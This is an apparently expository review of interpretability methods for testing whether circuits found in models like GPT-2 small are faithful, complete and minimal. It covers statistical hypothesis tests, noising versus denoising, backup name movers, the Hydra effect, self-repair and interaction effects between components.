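Here m(M \ C) is the score of the model with the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the same baseline as in their faithfulness ratio. A perfect circuit scores 0, so a lower "completeness" is better. With noising and the corrupted score as the baseline, completeness equals PDE_C / TE. It covers only the case where K is the whole circuit, so it measures necessity and can't detect every missing part. For example, in the chain from P to Q, the circuit {Q} scores a perfect 0 even though it omits P. Wang and colleagues' criterion rejects {Q} when K is empty, because Q can't produce the answer without P.

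The roughly 200 MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement also scored close to perfect on this kind of completeness, so the other neurons did little to compensate for them. Arora and colleagues never ablated the attention heads, so the score can't show whether the heads compensated.

A complete circuit may still contain parts that do nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues added a minimality criterion, under which every node v in the circuit must have some set K of other circuit nodes for which

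|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. K is there to deal with redundancy. In the circuit C₁ ∪ C₂, removing a node of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ works, but once C₂ is gone, removing the same node destroys the behaviour.

For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose K based on the head's own class. Removing all four S-inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and putting back head 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. They chose K more carefully for some other heads, and every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. This condition is much easier to satisfy than completeness, because it needs only one favourable K for each node, while completeness fails if there is a single unfavourable K. A head can also pass if removing it changes the score in the wrong direction. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing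 the third one, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Testing circuits as statistical hypotheses

Wang and colleagues had no formal rule for when a difference was small or large enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such judgements with statistical tests. They represented circuits as sets of edges and ablated edges mainly by inserting values from matched corrupted prompts. Each of their three strict tests has the null hypothesis that the circuit has an ideal property, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

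Equivalence asks whether the circuit performs like the model. If Δ is the circuit's score minus the model's score on a random prompt, the null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

With ε = 0.1, as in their experiments, this means the circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half passes.

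The independence test assesses whether a circuit is necessary. Its null hypothesis is that the score of the model without the circuit is statistically independent of the intact model's score. If the circuit does all the computation the task needs, the rest of the model should perform no better on prompts where the intact model does well than on other prompts. Shi and colleagues used a permutation test, which compares the measured dependence between the two scores with the dependence after shuffling how the scores are paired.

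A circuit can pass the independence test even if much of the behaviour survives ablation. If the ablated model scored 2.0 on every prompt, for example, its score would be independent of the intact model's. A circuit can also fail the test when ablation removes nearly all of the behaviour, if the small remaining score still varies with the intact model's. In IOI this could happen because the model assigns some names higher probability than others, which would affect both scores.

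The minimality test checks whether each edge e in a circuit matters more than an edge that should be irrelevant. Let δ(e) be the average absolute change in the circuit's score when e is removed. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and measured the same average change when one of the new edges was removed. The null hypothesis is that δ(e) exceeds the change for a random added edge with a probability above 0.9. Rejecting this hypothesis for even one edge, after correcting for multiple tests, means the circuit has an unnecessary part.

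The tests covered six circuits. Two were synthetic circuits in small transformers compiled from known programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the proportion of a certain token. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The sixth was the IOI circuit.

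| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The text makes clear that ticks in the published table mark passes and crosses mark failures, although the caption reverses them. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since a test with little data will rarely reject anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

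IOI's failure on minimality is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head mattered, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose K to reveal each one's contribution, while Shi and colleagues tested single edges with the rest of the circuit intact. Redundant parts pass the first test but can fail the second. When Shi and colleagues removed edges in order, least important first, they could discard about 20% of the IOI edges and about half of the greater-than edges with little effect on faithfulness.

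They also ran a more lenient test, called partial necessity, to see whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. Removing any of the four non-synthetic circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from outside that circuit. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could overlap with the circuit being tested, the docstring circuit no longer passed.

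For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. This can happen because putting corrupted values in every edge is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted prompt and −0.5 with the circuit noised. Noising the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.5, while noising everything lowers it by only 3.5. PDE_C is negative because the rest of the model combines its clean input with the circuit's corrupted values and gives the wrong answer the higher logit. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from a knockout isn't enough to judge a circuit by. A drop larger than the total effect doesn't make a circuit more than fully necessary.

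### A small necessary core in a large circuit

Punzo and colleagues found that their sufficient animacy circuits were large. To test necessity, they started from the full model on clean prompts and noised the highest-ranked groups. In all four models, noising just 20 groups reduced the surviving share of the effect to below 0.1.

| Model | Edge groups in the sufficient circuit | Share surviving without the top 20 | Share surviving without the most damaging other 20 |
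|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The last column comes from a control in which Punzo and colleagues ablated consecutive blocks of 20 groups from ranks 21 to 200, along with 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. None did nearly as much damage as ablating the top 20, so the collapse is specific to the top 20.

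A small core of this kind can be a bottleneck. The prompts differ only in the verb, and the connection from the input to MLP0 ranks among the most important in these models. If the core contains the main edges that bring the verb into the network, noising the core makes the model behave as if it had read the other verb. Thousands of later edges may then be needed to turn the verb into a preference for a living agent, although no small group of them is indispensable. Punzo and colleagues' analysis fits this interpretation, since MLP0 added little directly to the animacy score and the largest direct contributions came mostly from later MLPs.

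If so, the core is necessary for the task but is not where the model computes animacy. The same edges would be necessary for any other task that depends on the verb. This is a milder form of the problem of shared machinery, since the noised model still receives a normal sentence. A test could keep the same prompts and score something else that depends on the verb, such as whether the sentence continues with a word for a place or a time.

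If Punzo and colleagues measured sufficiency by restoring edges, as they describe, the two results may also reflect an interaction. Restoring a complete bottleneck would have recovered nearly everything, but their search included circuits of only 30 to 300 groups, and none of these reached 85%. On this reading, the core has a large TIE and a smaller PIE, as with an AND gate, and other edges must also carry clean information.

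Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by removing the core and repeating the search on the remaining edges. The best circuit they found recovered between 0.016 and 0.056 of the effect, depending on the model. This adds little to the ablation result, because any circuit made from the remaining edges also lacks the core. For Gemma, the backup search and the ablation give the same figure to three decimal places. Ablating an early bottleneck also cuts off information that any later backup would need, so the resulting collapse can't show that later components have no substitutes. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers can help when the name movers are missing because the S-inhibition heads still send them a signal. Punzo and colleagues note that their search doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy.

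### Restoring everything except the circuit

Denoise R tests necessity without taking anything away from a working model. None of the seven papers that Miller and colleagues compared used it to test faithfulness, and the necessity tests in this section all ablate the circuit instead. One reason to leave it out is that it sometimes repeats the result of noise R. Suppose that R doesn't feed the circuit and that the output is the sum of a contribution from C and one from R. Noise R then combines the circuit's clean values with R's corrupted ones, and denoise R does the reverse. The two outputs add up to Y(x) + Y(x′), so as shares of the total effect,

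noise R + denoise R = 1

A circuit that scores 0.8 on noise R must then score 0.2 on denoise R. This relation holds even if components in R read from the circuit, unlike the similar relation between noise R and noise C.

Denoise R adds information when these conditions fail. In an OR gate with parts A and B, the circuit {A} scores a perfect 1 on noise R. It also scores 1 on denoise R, where the target is 0, because the restored B produces the answer without A. Noise C reveals the same redundancy, but only noise C lets idle backups become active in response to the ablation. Running both tests can therefore help show whether the surviving route was already active or became active only after the ablation.

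The drawback is that denoise R counts against a circuit whenever a component outside it passes on the circuit's answer. Suppose the circuit computes c and writes it to the output, and a later component L, outside the circuit, copies c and writes a quarter as much:

L = c, and Y = c + 0.25L

On the clean prompt, c is 1 and the output Y is 1.25, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Noising the circuit sets c to 0, L copies the 0, and Y is 0, so the circuit is fully necessary by that test. Restoring R on the corrupted prompt leaves c at 0 but gives L its clean value of 1, so Y is 0.25, or 20% of the total effect.

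Relays of this kind are hard to avoid in a transformer, because any later component can read the answer from the residual stream and write it again. They are especially likely to affect the test of a circuit made only of attention heads if the experimenter counts the MLPs as part of R, since the restored MLPs will contain whatever they computed from the heads in the clean run. If the circuit is supposed to be the whole route from prompt to output, it should fail the test, because the relay is a missing part. But the relay is no evidence against the narrower claim that the circuit works out the answer. An experimenter can test that claim by restoring only the components of R that don't read from the circuit and letting the others recompute.

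## Why can a sufficient circuit look unnecessary?

A circuit can look sufficient but unnecessary when the model has a second way to reach the answer. This second route may be active all along or become active only when the first fails, and the two cases need different remedies.

### Gates made of components, and gates made of circuits

The AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda describe also determine which components a search can find. An experimenter who patches one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate by noising and neither by denoising. For an OR gate, the results are reversed. (Their paragraph on the OR gate twice has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising".)

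*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. Each input changes the output regardless of the other input's value, so noising and denoising both detect it. If the output ranges from 0 to 1, the interaction INT is 1 for an AND gate, −1 for an OR gate and 0 for an ADDER gate.

The same logic applies when the inputs are whole circuits. Here, one input is the proposed circuit, C, and the other is a route through the complement, R. The table gives the score in each experiment as a share of the total effect. The last row is for a backup in R that stays inactive while C works. This backup is like K in the earlier example with P, Q and K, except that it fully replaces C when C fails.

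| How C and R combine | Noise R | Denoise C | Noise C | Denoise R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR, both routes active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Idle backup in R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C meets both targets for necessity and neither for sufficiency in an AND gate, and the reverse in an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the last two rows differ on denoise R because restoring an idle backup only puts back its idle value.

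### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered this kind of redundancy when they knocked out the name movers of the IOI circuit and the model's performance fell only slightly. They then looked for heads whose direct effect on the logits had grown after the knockout, and found the eight backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each group matters. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 2.57 on the paper's prompts.

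| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 1.30 |

If the groups acted independently, ablating both would lower the logit difference by 0.58. Subtracting the second row from the third shows that ablating the name movers lowers it by 1.00 when the backups are also ablated, but by only 0.28 when they are intact. A researcher who ablated only the name movers would underestimate their effect by a factor of more than three. About half of the logit difference remains without all 11 heads, so other components must also push the output towards the right name.

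The backups were already somewhat active in the intact model, where their combined direct contribution to the logit difference was 0.57. That contribution rose to 1.68 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention and MLP layers by inserting values from other prompts.

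For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred next token with the total effect. They measured the total effect as the change in that logit when they ablated the layer and let later layers recompute. Despite its name, this total effect corresponds in size to the TIE, because the prompt stays the same and only the layer's value changes.

Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also damage later layers that depend on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. To find out why, they compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation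 the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the preferred token, which McGrath and colleagues call "erasure", and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was missing. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

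That figure does not mean that 70% of a layer's work is redundant. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model,

y = x + f(x, u)

in which x normally equals the input u. If f = −x, a later component always cancels x, and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x = u but becomes u when x is ablated, a backup replaces x, and y is always u. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, but only the second contains a backup.

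Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, partly erasing the first contribution. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. This is 70% less than the component's direct effect, even though nothing has replaced it. The TIE correctly measures the pair's net contribution of 0.3. When a real backup takes over, however, the TIE understates what the ablated component was contributing. In the Chinchilla model, the balance between backup and reduced erasure changed with depth, and by layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from reduced erasure.

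### Where self-repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to individual attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, for example, they ablated each head in turn over a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

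Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For some tokens there was almost none, and for others the model predicted the token better after the ablation than before. A researcher therefore cannot correct a head's ablation result with a fixed multiplier.

Some of the compensation comes from arithmetic and involves no other component. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

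Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose a logit is 15, and removing a head that contributed 0.5 to it shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. The effect on a logit difference should usually be weaker, because the difference is smaller than the logits. With a logit difference of 3.5, the same rescaling adds back only 0.07.

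Resample ablation of one head in Pythia-160M shrank the normalisation divisor on about 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest (the top 2%), and zero ablation shrank it on all of them. Rushing and Nanda give about 30% as a rough indication of normalisation's contribution, describing it in one place as a share of self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect.

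They also traced reduced erasure to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsible neurons change with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Later heads can compensate for an ablated head even if training did not create them as backups. McGrath and colleagues found this self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause. Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many layers can each improve the current prediction, and a head that completes a task also removes the signal that the task is unfinished.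 If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal stays in the residual stream and a later head responds to it.

Two observations about IOI support this hypothesis. The backup name movers also move names on other text without any ablation, and they start doing so in IOI when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive as input. But the hypothesis does not seem to hold for every head. Rushing and Nanda report an informal impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not self-repaired.

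Layer normalisation accounts for little of the growth in the backup name movers' effects in IOI. When Gong and colleagues fixed its divisors at their clean values, about 80% of that growth remained.

### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers had the same difficulty defining causes. Under a simple counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Noising a component on a clean prompt applies this test to a model.

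The test fails when two people throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if either throw had been missing, so by this test neither throw caused the damage. This is called overdetermination, and the equivalent in a model is an OR gate with both inputs active. The earlier example of Suzy and Billy is a case of preemption. Only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but the test does not count it as a cause because Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The same happens to a circuit with an idle backup, which can take over when the circuit is removed.

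*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this kind of problem to the interpretation of neural networks. Chen and colleagues use its analysis to describe two ways an incomplete circuit can mislead, preemption and non-transitivity. Causal dependence is non-transitive when A affects B and B affects the output, but A does not affect the output. Self-repair can produce this pattern. Noising a name mover changes what a backup writes, and changing what the backup writes changes the logits. But noising the name mover may barely change the logits, because the backup compensates for the loss. A researcher who builds a graph one link at a time therefore cannot assume that the first component in a path affects the last.

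One remedy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Mueller, is to intervene on combinations of components. Ablating Suzy and Billy together shows that the bottle's breaking depended on the pair. But the number of combinations to test grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the name movers and their backups are a group of 11 heads.

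McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output lies with the layer that produced it in the intact model or with the circuits that compensate after ablation. They suggest looking to Halpern's theory of actual causality. Theories of this kind can handle preemption by holding some facts at their actual values while removing the suspected cause. Billy's rock never actually touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

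Gong and colleagues ran an experiment of the same form. They ablated the name movers and froze the documented backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. By this test, the name movers contribute substantially to the answer on these prompts, even though the model can mostly do the task without them. *Slaying the Hydra* applies the same idea more widely by freezing randomly chosen components.

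### Searching with noising and denoising together

To address this problem, Chen and colleagues search for the circuit twice, once by noising edges and once by denoising them, and compare the results. They classify an edge found only by noising as part of an AND gate, an edge found only by denoising as part of an OR gate, and an edge found by both as part of an ADDER.

How much of an OR gate a search finds by noising alone depends on how it tests edges. ACDC, a greedy method, tests them one at a time and permanently removes those with little effect. If two inputs are interchangeable, it removes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which is now necessary. Reversing the order would give a different circuit. EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place, so neither input appears to matter and it may discard both.

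Chen and colleagues use the gate definitions to derive the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour and the smallest circuit whose removal destroys it. Both need every ADDER edge. The first also needs all the edges of each AND gate and any one edge of each OR gate, while the second also needs all the edges of each OR gate and any one edge of each AND gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size therefore favours circuits that leave out redundant routes.

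Their combined search looks for a circuit that keeps two distances small:

D[Y(x), Y(x, R(x′))] + D[Y(x′), Y(x′, R(x))]

Here Y is the full distribution over next tokens, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The first distance is a noise R test and the second is a denoise R test. The denoise test makes the search include both inputs of an OR gate, because any active route left in the complement would restore the answer.

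They tried this on GPT-2 small with IOI, the greater-than task and a task that requires choosing between pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, found by three methods: ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. Removing circuits found by the combined search damaged performance more than removing those found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. Circuits from the combined search also varied less across 30 runs with different random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs with noising alone differed on average by about 22 more edges than two runs of the combined search when using ACDC, and by about 90 more when using Edge Pruning.

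The combined search produced circuits about as faithful as those from noising alone, while denoising alone produced less faithful ones. In the preprint, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that this made it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing circuits directly. With EAP, however, circuits became clearly more faithful when the search included denoising. This fits the argument that EAP with noising alone can lose both inputs of an OR gate.

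The gates also fit the known IOI circuit. AND gates tended to join heads with different roles. For instance, an induction head needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges that fed the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one, as the definition predicts. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this only weakly confirms the label, because an edge is labeled OR only if the noising search did not select it.

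The proportions of the gates are less informative about the model because they vary with the circuit discovery method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges in the same model. The labels also assume that noising and denoising circuits are comparable when they have the same number of edges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify other gates, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on. If both inputs are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one, changing either input alone switches the gate on, so noising and denoising would both detect it and the method would label it an ADDER.

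The combined search also has a gap that matters more for self-repair. It finds redundant routes that are active on the clean prompt, but nothing makes it include a fully idle backup, because noise R and denoise R both hold that backup at its idle value. It therefore addresses overdetermination but can still miss preemption.

### Removing the main route first

Gong and colleagues look for idle backups with a method called conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. It generalises the way Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers. The researcher must supply a set S of primary components, and the method ranks all the other heads.

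1. Ablate each candidate head u in the intact model and record how the logits change.
2. Ablate S and record the new logits.
3. With S still ablated, ablate u as well and record how the logits change from step 2.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

A large positive result means that the head became more important when S was removed. The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change. The method can be used without knowing the right answer, and the compute it requires grows in proportion to the number of candidates because it does not test every combination.

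Gong and colleagues prove that methods that examine one component at a time in the intact model can fail. In their construction, the output is

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where z₀ collects the other contributions to the logits, w is the contribution that favours the answer, q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, the term with b vanishes. Ablating the backup changes nothing and its gradient is zero, exactly as for an irrelevant component with the same activation. When q is 0, the backup supplies the whole of w.

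For the IOI test, S contained the three name movers, and the goal was to find the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
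| Effect of ablating the head after removing S | 0.758 |
| CoAx: growth in effect, by subtraction | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, by division | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states helps. The exact formula matters less, since dividing the two effects did better than subtracting them, and a gradient-based version of the same comparison scored 0.938. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads in place of the name movers, matched for depth and ablation damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, and general damage does not explain it.

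A ranking can score high and still have many errors near the top, because so few heads are backups. On average, the top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups. The proof does not rule out detecting real backups in an intact model. Ranking heads by how they attend to the right name scored 0.96 without any ablation, but this works only if the researcher already knows what a name mover does.

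Gong and colleagues then tested whether the top eight heads complete the circuit by comparing how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name movers are removed. The difference was 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the documented circuit and 0.24 with the CoAx heads added. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal gave the smallest difference, 0.18, although that ranking is much worse at finding the documented backups. A circuit can thus match the model's loss without containing the right heads.

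Their claim that removing the CoAx heads closely reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups is too strong. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which is large given that removing all the name movers and documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. With randomly chosen heads in place of the CoAx heads, the gap was 1.24. The freezing experiment is better evidence that the CoAx heads take part in self-repair. Freezing them after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

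The evidence is weaker outside the documented IOI backups. The CoAx ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four types of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads CoAx chose did more damage than random ones in every model, but a gradient-based method that uses only the intact model did slightly better. Its average gain was 6.86 times the random damage, against 6.70 for CoAx. If Rushing and Nanda are right that induction heads are rarely self-repaired, these models may have had few idle backups to find.

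### Does a dormant backup belong in the circuit?

A circuit is supposed to explain how the model produces a behaviour, and a fully dormant backup plays no part in producing it. Its output is the same on both prompts, and removing it changes nothing. Including it means describing how the model responds to an experimenter's intervention, which may put the model in a state that no text could produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of pushing a model into such states, and the change in the normalisation divisor is a clear example. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backups fit badly into the usual attempts to define a circuit. Adding backups can also make a circuit less faithful, as happened when Wang and colleagues expanded their naive IOI circuit into the full one.

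One argument for including dormant components is that a causal explanation should cover what would happen if things were different. Gong and colleagues argue that a single circuit from the intact model can't fully explain a model that repairs itself, because the explanation must also cover how other components take over when that circuit fails. The practical case is strong when someone wants to remove a behaviour. If they relied on a list of active components, they could delete the entire active circuit and find that the model still does the task. A component that is dormant on some prompts can also be active on others. The backup name movers move names on other prompts, so a general description of how GPT-2 small moves names would have to include them even if no one ever ablated anything.

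These positions conflict only if the same circuit has to support two different claims. If the claim is about how the model computed its answer on the tested prompts, the circuit should exclude a fully dormant backup, and survival under noise C does not refute the claim. The circuit has to include the backup if the claim is that the model cannot do the task without the circuit, because otherwise that claim is false. Researchers also have to decide how little activity counts as dormant. The IOI backups already supplied 0.57 of the logit difference before Gong and colleagues removed anything, so as a group they belong in an account of the intact model too, though their role is smaller there than after the name movers are removed.

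## How large are interactions between components in real models?

Backups are one source of interaction, but any two components can interact if a later computation responds to both. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured these interactions, mostly in GPT-2 small. Noising one component at a time gives its total indirect effect (TIE), which is the sum of its pure indirect effect (PIE) and an interaction term (INT). On the IOI task, they found that INT was often larger than PIE.

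### Why every component has a bypass

An attention head in layer 9 adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read only the sum. The rest of that sum, which reaches them without passing through the head, is the head's bypass. It consists of the stream as it left layer 8 and the outputs of the other heads in layer 9. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream it reads, because the model adds the MLP's output to that stream. Noising a head on a clean prompt therefore combines a corrupted output with a clean bypass, and restoring the head on a corrupted prompt does the reverse.

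Let z be the corrupted stream just after the component, δ_M the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass. If Ψ is the function that later layers apply to the stream to produce the score, the four runs are

Y(x) = Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B)

Y(x′, M(x)) = Ψ(z + δ_M)

Y(x, M(x′)) = Ψ(z + δ_B)

Y(x′) = Ψ(z)

and INT is the first minus the second minus the third plus the fourth. If Ψ is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, each of z, δ_M, δ_B and the constant cancels, and INT is zero.

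Three one-dimensional examples show what curvature does. Let z = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3.

- If Ψ(z) = z, INT = 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0.
- If Ψ responds only above a threshold of 3, so that Ψ(z) = max(0, z − 3), INT = 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. Neither change is enough alone, as in an AND gate.
- If Ψ stops rising at 3, so that Ψ(z) = min(z, 3), INT = 3 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −2. The second change adds little once the first is there, as in an OR gate.

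In a transformer, the curvature comes from the attention weights, the MLPs' activation functions and layer normalisation. A head in the last layer has only one MLP and the final normalisation after it, so its INT should be small. This fits the published figures for GPT-2 small, where the three IOI heads in layer 11 have INTs of 0.002, 0.015 and 0.021, even though noising one of them changes the logit difference by 0.83.

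### When noising and denoising agree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked heads by TIE and by PIE. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, so the choice of test hardly affected the order. It was 0.509 for IOI with ABC prompts, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, the next size up.

The agreement result may largely reflect the choice of prompts. If the data contain every pair in both orders and a higher score always means a stronger preference for the verb form that fits the clean prompt, noising and denoising use the same runs. Each head's average TIE must then equal its average PIE, because the interactions cancel in the average, however large they are on single prompts. Data that are only roughly balanced would give a correlation just below 1. The first version of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reported that INT also collapsed on IOI when the corrupted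 prompt swapped one name for the other, and the same cancellation would produce that result.

INT was also near zero in 99 of 129 transformers produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns a human-written program into transformer weights. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on compiled models because they know the right circuit in advance. But a method that ignores interactions could do well on three quarters of these models and still fail on GPT-2, which was trained rather than compiled and has redundant parts that a programmer would have no reason to write.

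### Two rankings of the same heads

On IOI, the two scores rank the most important heads differently. The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | PIE | TIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
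| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Restoring head 9.9 raises the model's score by almost nine times as much as noising it lowers the score. For head 9.6, a name mover, the two tests even give opposite signs for the head's contribution, because noising it improves the score. Across the 26 circuit heads, the INTs add up to only 2.15 because positive and negative values cancel, while their absolute values add up to 12.35.

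The early heads have large positive INTs because the ABC prompts in these pairs use new names throughout, while the score still compares "Mary" with "John". Restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers' attention, but they can then copy only Alice, Bob or Charlie, so the logits of "Mary" and "John" barely move. Restoring these early heads therefore has much effect on the score only when clean names are present elsewhere in the model. A restored name mover doesn't depend on this, because its output already carries "Mary".

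The same fact may partly explain the name movers' negative INT. On an ABC prompt, the negative name movers have no "Mary" to attend to, so they counteract a restored name mover less than they would on the clean prompt. Removing a name mover on the clean prompt also causes some backups to compensate, which lowers its TIE.

Neither ranking would fully recover the documented circuit. The top 26 heads by TIE include 19 of the circuit's heads, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. TIE misses name mover 9.6 and four backups. PIE misses all the duplicate token and previous token heads, most of the induction heads and the S-inhibition head that ranks first by TIE. Both rankings also leave out the negative name movers because they use signed scores.

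Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues conclude that choosing a different score won't remove the problem, and that researchers should report INT as a result in its own right. A large INT is a sign that a head's importance depends on the prompt or on other heads. But it doesn't identify the reason, and the ABC prompts show that the experimenter's choice of corruption can be part of it.

### From single heads to sets

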